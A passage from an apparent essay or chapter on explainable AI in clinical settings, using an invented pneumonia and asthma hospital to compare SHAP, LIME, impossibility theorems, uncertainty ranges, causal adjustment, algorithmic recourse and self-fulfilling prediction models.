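The scores always add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive scoring rule has this property while also giving absent inputs a score of zero and never lowering an input's score when the model changes to depend on it more. They also showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the weights in step 4 follow a particular formula. The computation needed for exact scores grows quickly, because each extra input doubles the number of groups. With 20 inputs there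 are more than a million groups, so the software often estimates the scores from a sample.

For the invented hospital with 2,000 pneumonia patients, consider first a model that sees only whether a patient has asthma. It predicts a 7.5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 9.0% for the others, and its average over all patients is 8.85%. With a single input there is only one order, so for a patient with asthma the score is

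7.5 − 8.85 = −1.35 percentage points

The attribution correctly describes the model, which predicts a lower risk for asthma patients. But the lower risk reflects the intensive care they receive, so a doctor should not take the score to mean that asthma protects them.

### One model, one patient, opposite signs

Now suppose the model's inputs also include where each patient is treated, as they could for patients already in hospital. It predicts the death rates in the table, which are 5% for intensive care patients with or without asthma, 30% for ward patients with asthma, and 10% for ward patients without it.

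For a patient with asthma in intensive care, whose predicted risk is 5%, the two scores must add up to 5 − 8.85 = −3.85. To calculate them, the software needs the model's average output when the asthma is specified but the treatment is not, so it has to fill in the treatment somehow.

It can draw the treatment independently, from all 2,000 patients, of whom 27% were in intensive care and 73% on the ward. The average output is then 0.27 × 5 + 0.73 × 30 = 23.25%. Or it can draw the treatment from similar patients, those with asthma, 90% of whom were in intensive care. The average is then 0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × 30 = 7.5%.

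| | Missing input drawn independently | Missing input drawn from similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 8.85 | 8.85 |
| Output with asthma known | 23.25 | 7.5 |
| Output with intensive care known | 5 | 5 |
| Output with both known | 5 | 5 |
| Score for asthma | ½ [(23.25 − 8.85) + (5 − 5)] = **+7.2** | ½ [(7.5 − 8.85) + (5 − 5)] = **−0.675** |
| Score for intensive care | ½ [(5 − 8.85) + (5 − 23.25)] = **−11.05** | ½ [(5 − 8.85) + (5 − 7.5)] = **−3.175** |
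| Total | −3.85 | −3.85 |

The first row is the same in both columns because the software averages over real patients when it knows nothing.

One screen would show asthma raising the risk, with a red bar, and the other would show it lowering the risk, with a green bar. Both bars are calculated correctly. The independent draw pairs asthma with ward treatment far more often than this hospital does. The other draw keeps the combinations realistic but attributes to asthma part of the effect of the care that usually comes with it. An operator can't tell from the bars alone which draw the software used, so the interface or its documentation has to state it.

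### Are attributions "correlational"?

Hattab objects that LIME and SHAP are correlational. In his example, a high SHAP value for fever shows a doctor that a diagnostic model has learned to associate fever with a disease, but not whether the fever caused the disease or both had another cause. The objection combines three questions that have different answers: what changes the model's output, what the model learned from its data, and what would change the patient's outcome.

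**What changes the model's output** is a question about a computer program, and on this question Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020) offer a good reply to Hattab in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by drawing missing inputs from similar cases, but this is hard to compute, so they used independent draws as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent draws are the right method.

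Their simplest example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that are always equal. The model outputs the first input and ignores the second. If both are 1, drawing from similar cases gives the ignored input a score of 0.25, because knowing it reveals the other. Independent draws give it zero, which is the score people would want for an input the model doesn't use.

A program's inputs cause its output. Setting one input by hand, written do(X), leaves the other inputs unchanged, so the software should draw their values independently of the one it set. SHAP with independent draws therefore measures the causal effect of inputs on the model's output. LIME does too, roughly, since it changes the inputs and reruns the model. Only the version of SHAP that draws the other inputs from similar cases is fairly called "correlational."

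The model learned an association in the hospital's records that partly reflects the habits of the doctors who produced them. An attribution that reveals this association is working correctly, and any accurate account of the asthma-only model would have to include the −1.35. A better explanation method won't remove the correlation, because it is in the model. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that correcting a misleading attribution takes causal knowledge of how the data arose.

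Even if Janzing and colleagues are right, a feature attribution does not show **what would change the patient's outcome**. They distinguish a patient's true features from the values entered into the model, and note that the output is part of the system, not the outside world. Changing "asthma: yes" to "asthma: no" in the record changes the forecast but not the patient's lungs. Likewise, a drug that reduces a fever may lower the forecast of a model that uses temperature without affecting the infection.

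*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that independent draws ignore how changing one real feature can change another. In the invented hospital, asthma is one of the reasons doctors choose intensive care. If the calculation lets asthma affect the treatment, and nothing else influences both, the score for asthma is again −0.675. That score reasonably describes how asthma affects the risk while doctors keep their present habits, but it doesn't help a doctor decide where to send the patient.

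Hattab's conclusion is therefore right for an operator, although calling the methods "correlational" gives the wrong reason for some of them. Even a well-designed experiment on a program provides no evidence about a treatment unless the program correctly represents what the treatment does.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of models, an attribution need not even predict how the *model* would respond if an input changed.

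Suppose a model forecasts risk from body temperature alone. It gives a patient at 39°C a risk of 20% and the average patient 12%, so the SHAP score for temperature is +8 percentage points. At 39°C, the forecast could still be rising with temperature, or it could have peaked at 38.5°C and be falling. The score is +8 in both cases because it measures only the difference between this patient's forecast and the average patient's, so the operator can't use it to tell whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the forecast.

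The theorem generalises this to many inputs. It assumes that the attribution method is *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference from the average, and *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP with independent draws satisfies both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, another popular method. The input must vary continuously, and some of the cases used for the average must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. The model must also belong to a family flexible enough to change shape over one range of inputs without changing shape over another, as neural networks generally are.

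Under these assumptions, for any two ways the model might behave near the patient, such as rising and falling, there are always two models, one of each kind, with exactly the same score. A user who sees only the score has to give the same answer for both. The paper shows that, in the worst case over all models in the family, the share of rising models the user correctly identifies and the share of falling ones add up to no more than 100%, which the user could achieve by tossing a coin.

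Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. For one very simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three standard image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted which way the output moved and whether it moved much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain slope of the model's output sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

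The networks were small by current standards, but larger ones are unlikely to be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that results were better on tabular data because the models trained on it were simple.

The paper cites a study of cancer drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's result. Without further assumptions, that inference is not guaranteed to be better than a guess.

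The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because every method recovers their slope, or to the slope itself, which reliably describes very small changes. It doesn't cover LIME, which is not complete and linear in the required sense, though the experiments give little reason to rely on LIME. The proof does not extend to SHAP with draws from similar cases, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result. The theorem also doesn't apply to the pneumonia model, whose inputs are only yes or no, but the same gap between score and effect appears there. Asthma scores +7.2 or −0.675, but changing this patient's record to "no asthma" leaves the forecast at exactly 5%.

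That last check is also the best way around the problem. An operator who wants to know what the model would predict with a different input should have a button that reruns the model with that input. One run answers that question exactly, but broader questions take more runs. The paper estimates that testing whether a model reacts to small changes anywhere in a group of 10 inputs takes about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms, and even that requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change. A developer can run this test before release, and an operator rarely needs it.

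### Why methods disagree and scores wobble

Different attribution methods often give different answers for the same case. The two versions of SHAP already disagree about the asthma patient, and LIME gives further answers that depend on how it weights variants of the patient. There are four variants, with and without asthma, in intensive care and on the ward. If each change from the original patient divides a variant's weight by four, the best-fitting sum gives asthma +4 and intensive care −21. If all four variants count equally, it gives +10 and −15.

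| Method | Asthma | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, independent draws | +7.2 | −11.05 |
| SHAP, draws from similar patients | −0.675 | −3.175 |
| LIME, nearby variants count more | +4 | −21 |
| LIME, all variants count equally | +10 | −15 |
| Change one input and rerun | 0 | −25 |

The rows measure somewhat different things. SHAP compares the patient with the average, while the others compare having an input with not having it. But a screen would probably label them all "importance".

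In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. In this model, asthma makes no difference in intensive care but a 20-point difference on the ward. A single score for asthma has to combine these two effects, and each method combines them differently. To reduce the disagreement, the researchers divide the cases into regions with weaker interactions and explain each region separately.

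The obvious way to divide the pneumonia model into regions is by place of treatment. In intensive care, asthma then scores 0 under either version of SHAP. On the ward, where the average prediction is 10.3%, asthma scores +19.7 for a patient who has it. A doctor can understand the model much better from these two scores than from any single bar. With 50 inputs, though, no manageable number of regions will remove every interaction.

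Scores can also be unstable when the forecast is stable. Only 20 patients with asthma were on the ward, and six of them died, but by chance there could easily have been four or eight deaths. With four deaths, the independent-draw score for asthma would fall from +7.2 to +3.6, and with eight it would rise to +10.8. The forecast for the patient in intensive care would be 5% in either case, because none of those 20 patients was in intensive care. The score depends on them only because calculating it involves treating this patient as if they were on the ward.

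A stable forecast can have an unstable explanation, and a confidence figure for the forecast does not cover the explanation. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, note that small, realistic changes to the inputs can shift SHAP values a lot. In models built from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, small changes to the training data can alter the trees and make SHAP values even less stable.

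### Showing or withholding a doubtful attribution

If scores are uncertain, an interface can show a range instead of a single number. Zhu and colleagues compute this range by finding how far each score could move if a few extra cases with unknown outcomes joined the training data. The tests in the tree stay the same, and only the risks at its end points change. In the pneumonia model, the end point for asthma patients on the ward has 6 deaths among 20 patients, or 30%. With two extra patients, the risk there could be as low as 6/22 (27%) or as high as 8/22 (36%). Across every way of distributing the two patients over the tree, the score for asthma ranges from about +6.2 to +9.5.

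The range is easy to explain to a user, who only has to choose the number of extra patients. But it tests sensitivity rather than stating a probability. Here it is narrower than the range that ordinary chance could produce (+3.6 to +10.8), and an operator might easily mistake one for the other.

Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2026), in *UbiQTree*, go further and divide the variation in SHAP values into parts. Hattab is one of the authors, and his paper on causal control cites UbiQTree as evidence that an interface could be supplied with such information. The method considers how an input's score varies over different training data and different collections of trees, and separates the variance as follows:

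total = aleatoric + epistemic − entanglement

The last term covers the overlap between the two kinds of uncertainty, which can mix when, for example, the patients change. A developer who finds a large epistemic part has a reason to collect better data or improve the model before anyone relies on the score.

The labels can mislead, however. Dubey and colleagues define the aleatoric part as the variation between models trained on the same data, which comes from random choices in building the trees, not from chance in the cases themselves. A doctor who read "high data noise" on the screen would think the patients were unpredictable, when the cause could be how the software built its trees. The same group applies the idea to image recognition in *UbiQVision* (2025).

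In *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) argue that most earlier ranges for SHAP values hold the trained model fixed, so they omit uncertainty about whether it is the right model. Their method, RuleSHAP, produces a range for each person's scores that includes this uncertainty. They used it to study risk factors for high cholesterol and blood pressure, where the aim is to tell real patterns from noise, so the method is more useful to a researcher than to someone deciding about a patient within minutes.

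Another option is to withhold the explanation. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) compared the model's epistemic uncertainty in each case with how much the explanation changed after small changes to the inputs. Across four tabular datasets and five kinds of model, explanations were much less stable where uncertainty was high. They were also less *faithful*, meaning that they matched the model's behaviour less well. The system can therefore estimate uncertainty first and, when it is high, either skip the explanation or use a slower, more thorough method.

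Checking uncertainty first adds little compute. Estimating it may take 50 runs of the model, whereas LIME commonly takes 5,000. If the system skips the explanation for a fifth of cases, the total compute is 0.01 + 0.80 = 81% of what explaining every case would take. For an operator, this saving matters less than what the screen shows in place of the explanation. An empty space looks like a fault, so the screen should state that the case is unlike the training data and that no reliable explanation is available. That message is probably more useful than the scores would have been.

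Explaining the model's uncertainty instead of its forecast may also help. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) applies the Shapley calculation to how unsure the model is. Ordinary SHAP gives zero to an input that has no effect on the forecast, even if that input determines how widely the outcomes scatter around the forecast. If a screen showed that most of the doubt came from one odd laboratory value, the operator could repeat the test.

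None of these remedies solves the asthma problem. With records from a million patients in the same hospital, the range around −1.35 would shrink to almost nothing and there would be no reason to withhold the score, but the score would still mislead anyone who used it to decide on treatment.

### The case for attributions

The best argument for attributions is that they help developers find faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" and was 94% accurate on messages outside its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned the format of the message headers, and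 it would have failed on messages from anywhere else.

They also describe a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly related to the diagnosis. A model can rely on such an accidental correlation and score well in testing. An operator would easily notice the problem if the identification number appeared at the top of a list of reasons, but would have great difficulty finding it from the predictions alone. In their experiments, people without expertise used LIME to pick the better of two models, and improved a poor one by removing words it should not have used.

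The −1.35 for asthma is useful in the same way. It is bad advice for a doctor treating a patient, but a doctor reviewing the model before release would see at once that something is wrong with the model. Attributions would also have helped the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s look for other harmful patterns in their neural networks. Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly.

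The impossibility theorems limit this defence without defeating it. If a SHAP score calculated with independent draws is exact and not zero, the model uses that input in at least some cases. A suspicious score is therefore a good reason to investigate, and a developer can remove the input and rerun the model to see what happens. A score near zero doesn't show that the model ignores the input, because positive and negative effects may have cancelled out, so it is a poor reason to stop investigating.

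If the blood test scores high in the list beside the model's 80%, the doctor who estimated 30% has good reason to look at it. But the score doesn't measure how much new evidence the model has, because attribution methods divide credit between related inputs in different ways. If the interface let the doctor rerun the model without the cough, the change in the forecast would show more directly how much the model had relied on it.

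### Legitimate and illegitimate uses

| Use | Legitimate? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding inputs the model should not rely on, such as an identification number | Yes | Remove the input and test again; a clean list does not clear the model |
| Choosing which input values to check for errors | Yes | Compare them with the original record |
| Asking experts whether a learned pattern makes sense | Yes | Someone who knows how the data arose |
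| Seeing whether the model used evidence the operator already has | With caution | A rerun without the shared evidence |
| Comparing scores between patients or systems | With caution | The same method, the same way of filling in missing inputs and the same reference group |
| Predicting how the forecast would respond to a changed input | No | A rerun with the new value |
| Concluding from a score near zero that an input doesn't matter | No | Reruns over the whole range of values |
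| Accepting a forecast because its reasons look plausible | No | The model's measured accuracy on similar cases |
| Choosing a treatment, or advising someone what to change | No | Evidence about the effect of the intervention itself |

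## Explain what an intervention would change

A doctor deciding where to treat a pneumonia patient with asthma has to compare two numbers, the patient's risk of dying in intensive care and on the ward. A risk score gives only one number, and SHAP values explain only that number. To get both, the designer needs a causal model, which represents how the patient's condition and the doctors' choices produce the outcome. The work has six steps:

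1. State the decision, including the options, the patients it concerns and the outcome that matters.
2. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects.
3. Check whether the diagram and the available data are enough to work out the effect of each option.
4. If they are, estimate the effects.
5. Attach the uncertainty, including any doubt about the diagram.
6. Phrase the answer as a comparison of the options.

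In the invented hospital with 2,000 pneumonia patients, the options are intensive care and the ward, and the outcome is death from pneumonia. The diagram has three arrows because asthma affects both where doctors send a patient and the risk of dying, and the place of treatment also affects the risk of dying.

### Three levels of question

A *structural causal model* consists of such a diagram and an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes. For the hospital, the equations have this form:

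asthma = background causes

treatment = f(asthma, the doctors' other reasons)

death = g(asthma, treatment, other causes of death)

Sending a patient to the ward is the *intervention* do(treatment = ward), which replaces the equation for treatment with "treatment = ward" and leaves the other two equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas and the igniter. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it sets the flame directly. This affects the meat but not the gas knob, because an intervention's effects only follow the arrows forwards.

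Finding a patient on the ward is therefore good evidence that they don't have asthma, since only 20 of the 1,460 ward patients (1.4%) had it. But sending a patient there doesn't change whether they have asthma. If doctors sent everyone to the ward, 10% of its patients would have asthma, and its death rate would rise even if the care stayed the same.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels.

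| Level | General question | In the invented hospital | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X indicate about Y? | What share of ward patients die? | 10.3% |
| Intervention | What happens to Y if we do X? | What share would die if everyone went to the ward? | 12% |
| Counterfactual | Would Y have been different if X had been? | Would an asthma patient who died on the ward have survived in intensive care? | At least 83% likely |

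Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of this mathematics, argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Records of the same kind from a million patients would let the hospital estimate the 10.3% more precisely, but to get from there to the 12%, it would still have to assume something about how its doctors choose.

### From the table to an answer

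The 10.3% comes from 150 deaths among the 1,460 ward patients. To find out what would happen if everyone went to the ward, take the ward's death rate in each asthma group and weight it by that group's share of all patients. Statisticians call this *adjustment*:

P(death | do(ward)) = Σ P(death | ward, a) × P(a) = 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

Here a stands for whether the patient has asthma. The same calculation for intensive care gives 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 5% = 5%. On average, intensive care lowers the risk by 7 percentage points, whereas the raw death rate is 5.3 points lower with intensive care.

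A doctor with one patient needs the risk of death for that patient's group, which is 30% on the ward and 5% in intensive care for patients with asthma, and 10% and 5% for patients without it. These figures also help when intensive care can take only 540 patients. Moving the 20 asthma patients on the ward into intensive care, in place of 20 patients without asthma, would prevent about five deaths and cause about one. The 5% estimate for sending everyone to intensive care is much less useful, because it depends on the unit working as well with 2,000 patients as with 540.

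Adjustment gives the right answer only if, within each asthma group, the doctors' choice of treatment was unrelated to other factors that affected whether patients died. This condition fails if there is a *hidden common cause*, which influences both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the records. Diagrams often mark a hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 asthma patients have severe asthma, and that 30% of the mild cases and 60% of the severe cases would die on the ward. Suppose also that the doctors kept only mild cases there. The table would look the same, with six deaths among 20 patients. But if all 200 went to the ward, 45% would die, not the 30% in the table. Recording severity would reveal this problem but not solve it, because no severe case was on the ward.

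Leaving out a variable doesn't always bias the estimate. Doctors suggested to Caruana's team that asthma patients also sought care sooner. If arriving early improves survival but doesn't affect where doctors send a patient, adjusting for asthma is still enough. But if early arrivals look less ill and so end up on the ward, early arrival is a hidden common cause of placement and survival. A designer can't tell from the table which is true and has to ask the doctors.

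Chance adds more uncertainty. With six deaths among 20 patients, the true death rate of asthma patients on the ward could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%. For patients without asthma, 144 deaths among 1,440 narrow the range to about 9% to 12%. The estimate is weakest for asthma patients on the ward because doctors avoided sending them there. Records are usually least informative about the actions that people considered dangerous. If no asthma patient had ever gone to the ward, any figure on the screen for that group would be extrapolated from other patients.

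A good message for the doctor might be, "Among patients with asthma, about 5 in 100 died in intensive care and 30 in 100 on the ward. The ward figure is from only 20 patients and could be between 15 and 52 in 100. If those patients had milder asthma than this patient, the ward is more dangerous for this patient than it looks here." This compares the two options and prompts the doctor to check whether the ward patients had milder asthma.

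### Would intensive care have saved this patient?

After an asthma patient dies on the ward, an inquiry may ask whether intensive care would have saved them. Nobody can observe the answer, because the same patient can't receive both kinds of care. But Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that death rates still limit how high or low the probability of survival in intensive care could have been for that patient.

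Take 100 asthma patients like those on the ward. On the ward 30 of them would die, and in intensive care five would. So at most five of the 30 would have died in either place, and intensive care would have saved at least 25 of the 30, or 83%. The general formula for this lower limit is

1 − (risk in intensive care ÷ risk on the ward) = 1 − 5/30 = 83%

The true figure could be higher than 83% because intensive care may kill some patients who would have survived on the ward, for instance through an infection from a ventilator. If any of the five deaths in intensive care happened this way, then intensive care saved more than 25 of the 30 patients who would have died on the ward. The figure is exactly 83% only if none did. A trial that compared the two death rates couldn't settle this, because it would observe each patient in only one place.

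Courts have often held a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. Tian and Pearl point out that this is a cautious reading of "more probable than not". By the formula, a doubled risk means at least a 50% chance that the person would have escaped harm without the exposure.

The lower limit of 83% relies on the same assumption as the adjustment, and on the same 20 patients. If the true death rate on the ward is 15%, the limit falls to 67%. If the doctors kept only mild cases on the ward, 83% is probably too low, since mild cases would probably have done better than average in intensive care.

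### Counterfactuals about the model

Many systems offer a similar-sounding *counterfactual explanation*, which gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the model's output, such as "if your savings had been $30,000, the system would have approved your loan". Anyone can check this by rerunning the model. But it describes only the model, and acting on it may be needlessly hard or may not work.

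*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a lender whose model approves a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000. If only one input changes, the applicant needs either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings. But if people looking for a home save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which brings the score to $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

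*Causal recourse* means looking for the least demanding actions while accounting for such knock-on effects. Ignoring them can also lead to advice that fails. A farming team might learn that its predicted rice yield would be higher at a higher altitude if nothing else changed. But if the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving the paddy uphill may leave the prediction unchanged.

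The effect also depends on whether an action overrides a variable's usual causes or adds to them. In Karimi and colleagues' examples, a greenhouse can fix the temperature regardless of altitude, while a dose of insulin adds to a patient's insulin without switching off the body's own regulation. An interface that calculated the effect of setting the insulin level to an exact value would describe an action the doctor can't take.

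On a German credit dataset, the researchers compared causal recourse with ordinary counterfactual explanations for 50 people whom a model had rated as risky. By the researchers' measure, following the ordinary explanations would take 39% more effort on average with one kind of model and 65% more with another. For one man, the ordinary explanation amounted to waiting six years, and the causal one to waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. These figures depend on a diagram that the researchers assumed and equations that they fitted to the data, so they don't show that real borrowers would save effort.

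Even causal recourse aims to change the model's output, so a borrower could win approval without becoming more likely to repay. A doctor wants the patient to survive and therefore needs a causal model whose outcome is survival rather than the risk score.

### How explanations change people's beliefs

People readily take an explanation of what would change an AI system's prediction as advice about what would change the real outcome. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked participants to advise Tom, an imaginary friend who wanted a higher salary. Participants rated nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read an explanation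 for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read the explanations recommended the actions more strongly than either of the other groups. But they didn't rate the factors as more predictive of salary than the group that had seen only the prediction. The explanations apparently changed their beliefs about which actions would raise a salary, but not about which factors go along with a high one. The effect was fairly small and didn't clearly appear for an advanced degree or a change of sector, which people already thought worthwhile.

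A second experiment, with 271 people, produced the same effect and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations, not causes. Their recommendations were about as strong as those of people who had seen only the prediction. Doctors may react differently from members of the public advising an imaginary friend. Still, such a note adds only a line of text, and any interface with counterfactual explanations should include one. The interface should also show an estimate of the real effect where one exists, since an operator who learns only that an explanation isn't causal still has to choose an action.

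More control over the explanations doesn't necessarily help people understand the model. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave 64 students half an hour to explore a model whose inputs were labelled only with letters. All the students could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. One group had fixed settings, a second had settings that the computer varied at random, and a third used sliders to choose which inputs the counterfactuals should tend to change or leave alone.

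The slider group explored about twice as much as the group with fixed settings, but all three groups scored between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10 on understanding the model. The slider group reported more frustration and mental effort than the fixed group and rated their understanding lower, at 3.1 out of 7 compared with 4.3. The task was fairly easy, which left little room for improvement, and a study of this size could miss a modest benefit. Kölmel and colleagues suggest sensible default settings and short notes on what each adjustment would test. Even sliders that worked well would give the user control over the explanation but not the outcome.

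### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can remain accurate while its use makes patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefited most.

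In an invented example with 100 patients of each kind, 60 with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survive six months when everyone gets radiotherapy. Under the new policy, 60 patients with slow tumours still survive, because radiotherapy wasn't prolonging their lives, but only 20 with fast tumours do. The policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months, but the model's score on the ranking measure from the pneumonia study improves from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients it predicted would die now die more often.

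Conversely, if a model flags high-risk patients and doctors save them with extra treatment, the forecast looks wrong, and the hospital may drop a useful tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and again after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome it predicts.

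The proofs cover a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. Even so, it seems safe to conclude that calibration and accuracy tests are useful before a hospital deploys a model, but that afterward the hospital also has to track who gets which treatment and how patients fare. If the hospital had moved asthma patients to the ward, the pneumonia model would eventually have failed a calibration test, but only after some of those patients had died.

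The best test that van Amsterdam and colleagues propose is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. For new models, they recommend predicting the outcome under each possible treatment.

### When nobody knows the diagram

All of these calculations need a diagram, as would the "causal engine" that Hattab proposes for interfaces. Karimi and colleagues admit that the true causal model is "rarely known". *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that recourse can't be guaranteed without the full model. It also cites a later method that needs just the diagram but offers only a high probability of success. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) adds that causal models built from observations usually rest on assumptions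 that are hard to check, such as the absence of hidden common causes.

Data can rule out some diagrams, but often not the important ones. Pearl notes that when a diagram has an arrow between every pair of variables, as the hospital's does, no pattern in the data could contradict it. So the 12% figure depends entirely on the diagram being right.

*Causal discovery* programs try to work out the diagram from the data, but they can get it badly wrong, as the invented table shows. Many of these programs leave out the arrow between two variables that look unrelated. Asthma and death look unrelated here because 7.5% of asthma patients died, compared with 9.0% of the others, and with only 200 asthma patients that gap could easily be due to chance. But both are clearly related to treatment. The standard inference from that pattern is that both cause treatment, so the program would report that dying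 causes patients to go to the ward.

Anyone would spot this mistake, because death comes after treatment, but a similar mistake among 50 sensor readings from a factory might go unnoticed. With many more patients, the program would detect that asthma and death are related, but it would then find every pair of variables related and couldn't determine the direction of any arrow.

Language models offer a quicker way to get a diagram. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that systems trained only on observational data can learn only associations, and it counts nearly all current language models among them. On this view, any causal reasoning they seem to do comes from regularities in their training data. The argument is sound for a system trained on a table of hospital records. But language models also learn from trial reports and textbooks that state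 causes outright, so they can repeat a correct causal claim without having run the experiment. Testing is still needed to show whether their diagrams are any good.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses code to improve language models' causal reasoning. A program's rules are explicit, so we can work out exactly what it would have done with a different input. Doctors' reasons for choosing a ward are mostly unwritten, and a model that reasons well about code may not be able to identify them. For now, a designer can reasonably ask a language model for possible hidden causes and take the list to people who know the ward. Before relying on the model's diagrams, the designer should test the model on decisions whose effects have already been measured in trials, preferably ones too recent to be in its training data.

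There are better ways to deal with doubt about the diagram than leaving it out. Someone still has to decide what to do, and Karimi and colleagues point out that anyone who acts on an ordinary counterfactual explanation also assumes a causal model, usually one in which no input affects any other.

A randomised trial removes the need to know why doctors choose one treatment over another, because it assigns treatments at random. Caruana and colleagues observe that randomising patients' care is usually unethical, and no hospital should send asthma patients to the ward at random. Trials are easier to justify where experts are truly unsure. They are often easy to run in software operations, where a team can first try a change on a few randomly chosen servers. Engineers may also know much of the diagram for a machine because they designed it.

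When a trial is impossible, a designer can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. The earlier estimate of 54 deaths, instead of nine, among the 180 asthma patients in intensive care assumed they had the same risk as the 20 on the ward, and a different assumption would give a different total.

| Assumption about the 180 patients | Deaths if they had gone to the ward |
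|---|---|
| Same risk as the 20 on the ward | 54 (30%) |
| 100 severe cases with a 60% risk, 80 mild cases with a 30% risk | 84 (47%) |
| Half the risk of the 20 on the ward | 27 (15%) |
| One-sixth of the risk of the 20 on the ward | 9 (5%) |
| No assumption | 0 to 180 |

The ward would have been as safe as intensive care for the 180 patients only if their risk was one-sixth that of the patients already on the ward. This is hard to believe, since doctors generally send sicker patients to intensive care. So the 30% estimate may be quite inaccurate, but the advice to keep asthma patients in intensive care is probably still sound.

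An interface can treat rival diagrams the same way and show the answer under each. If the same action is best under all of them, the operator doesn't need to determine which diagram is right. Otherwise, the operator knows which fact to find out before acting.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) covers cases where the data can't determine an effect exactly but can limit its range. By Tian and Pearl's formulas, which need no assumption about how doctors choose, between 3% and 93% of the 200 asthma patients would die if all of them went to the ward. The range is this wide because only 20 patients went there, of whom 6 died, and the data don't show how many of the other 180 would have died there. If all 200 went to intensive care, between 4.5% and 14.5% would die. The limits are almost worthless for the ward because doctors rarely sent patients there, but they are useful for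 intensive care, the usual choice.

Sometimes the interface should give no estimate. Pearl describes causal software that takes a question, a diagram and data, and exits with "FAILURE" when the diagram and data are not enough to answer the question. An operator also needs the reason, such as "No estimate for severe asthma on the ward, because no such patient has been treated there."

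## Give the operator controls that take effect

Knowing that the ward is six times as dangerous as intensive care for a patient with asthma helps a doctor only if the doctor can still change where the patient goes. The hospital's software might wait for the doctor's approval before it books a bed, or it might book one unless the doctor objects. The two designs can look alike on the screen, but if the doctor is busy elsewhere, the first books no bed and the second books one without the doctor's review.

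### Approval or veto

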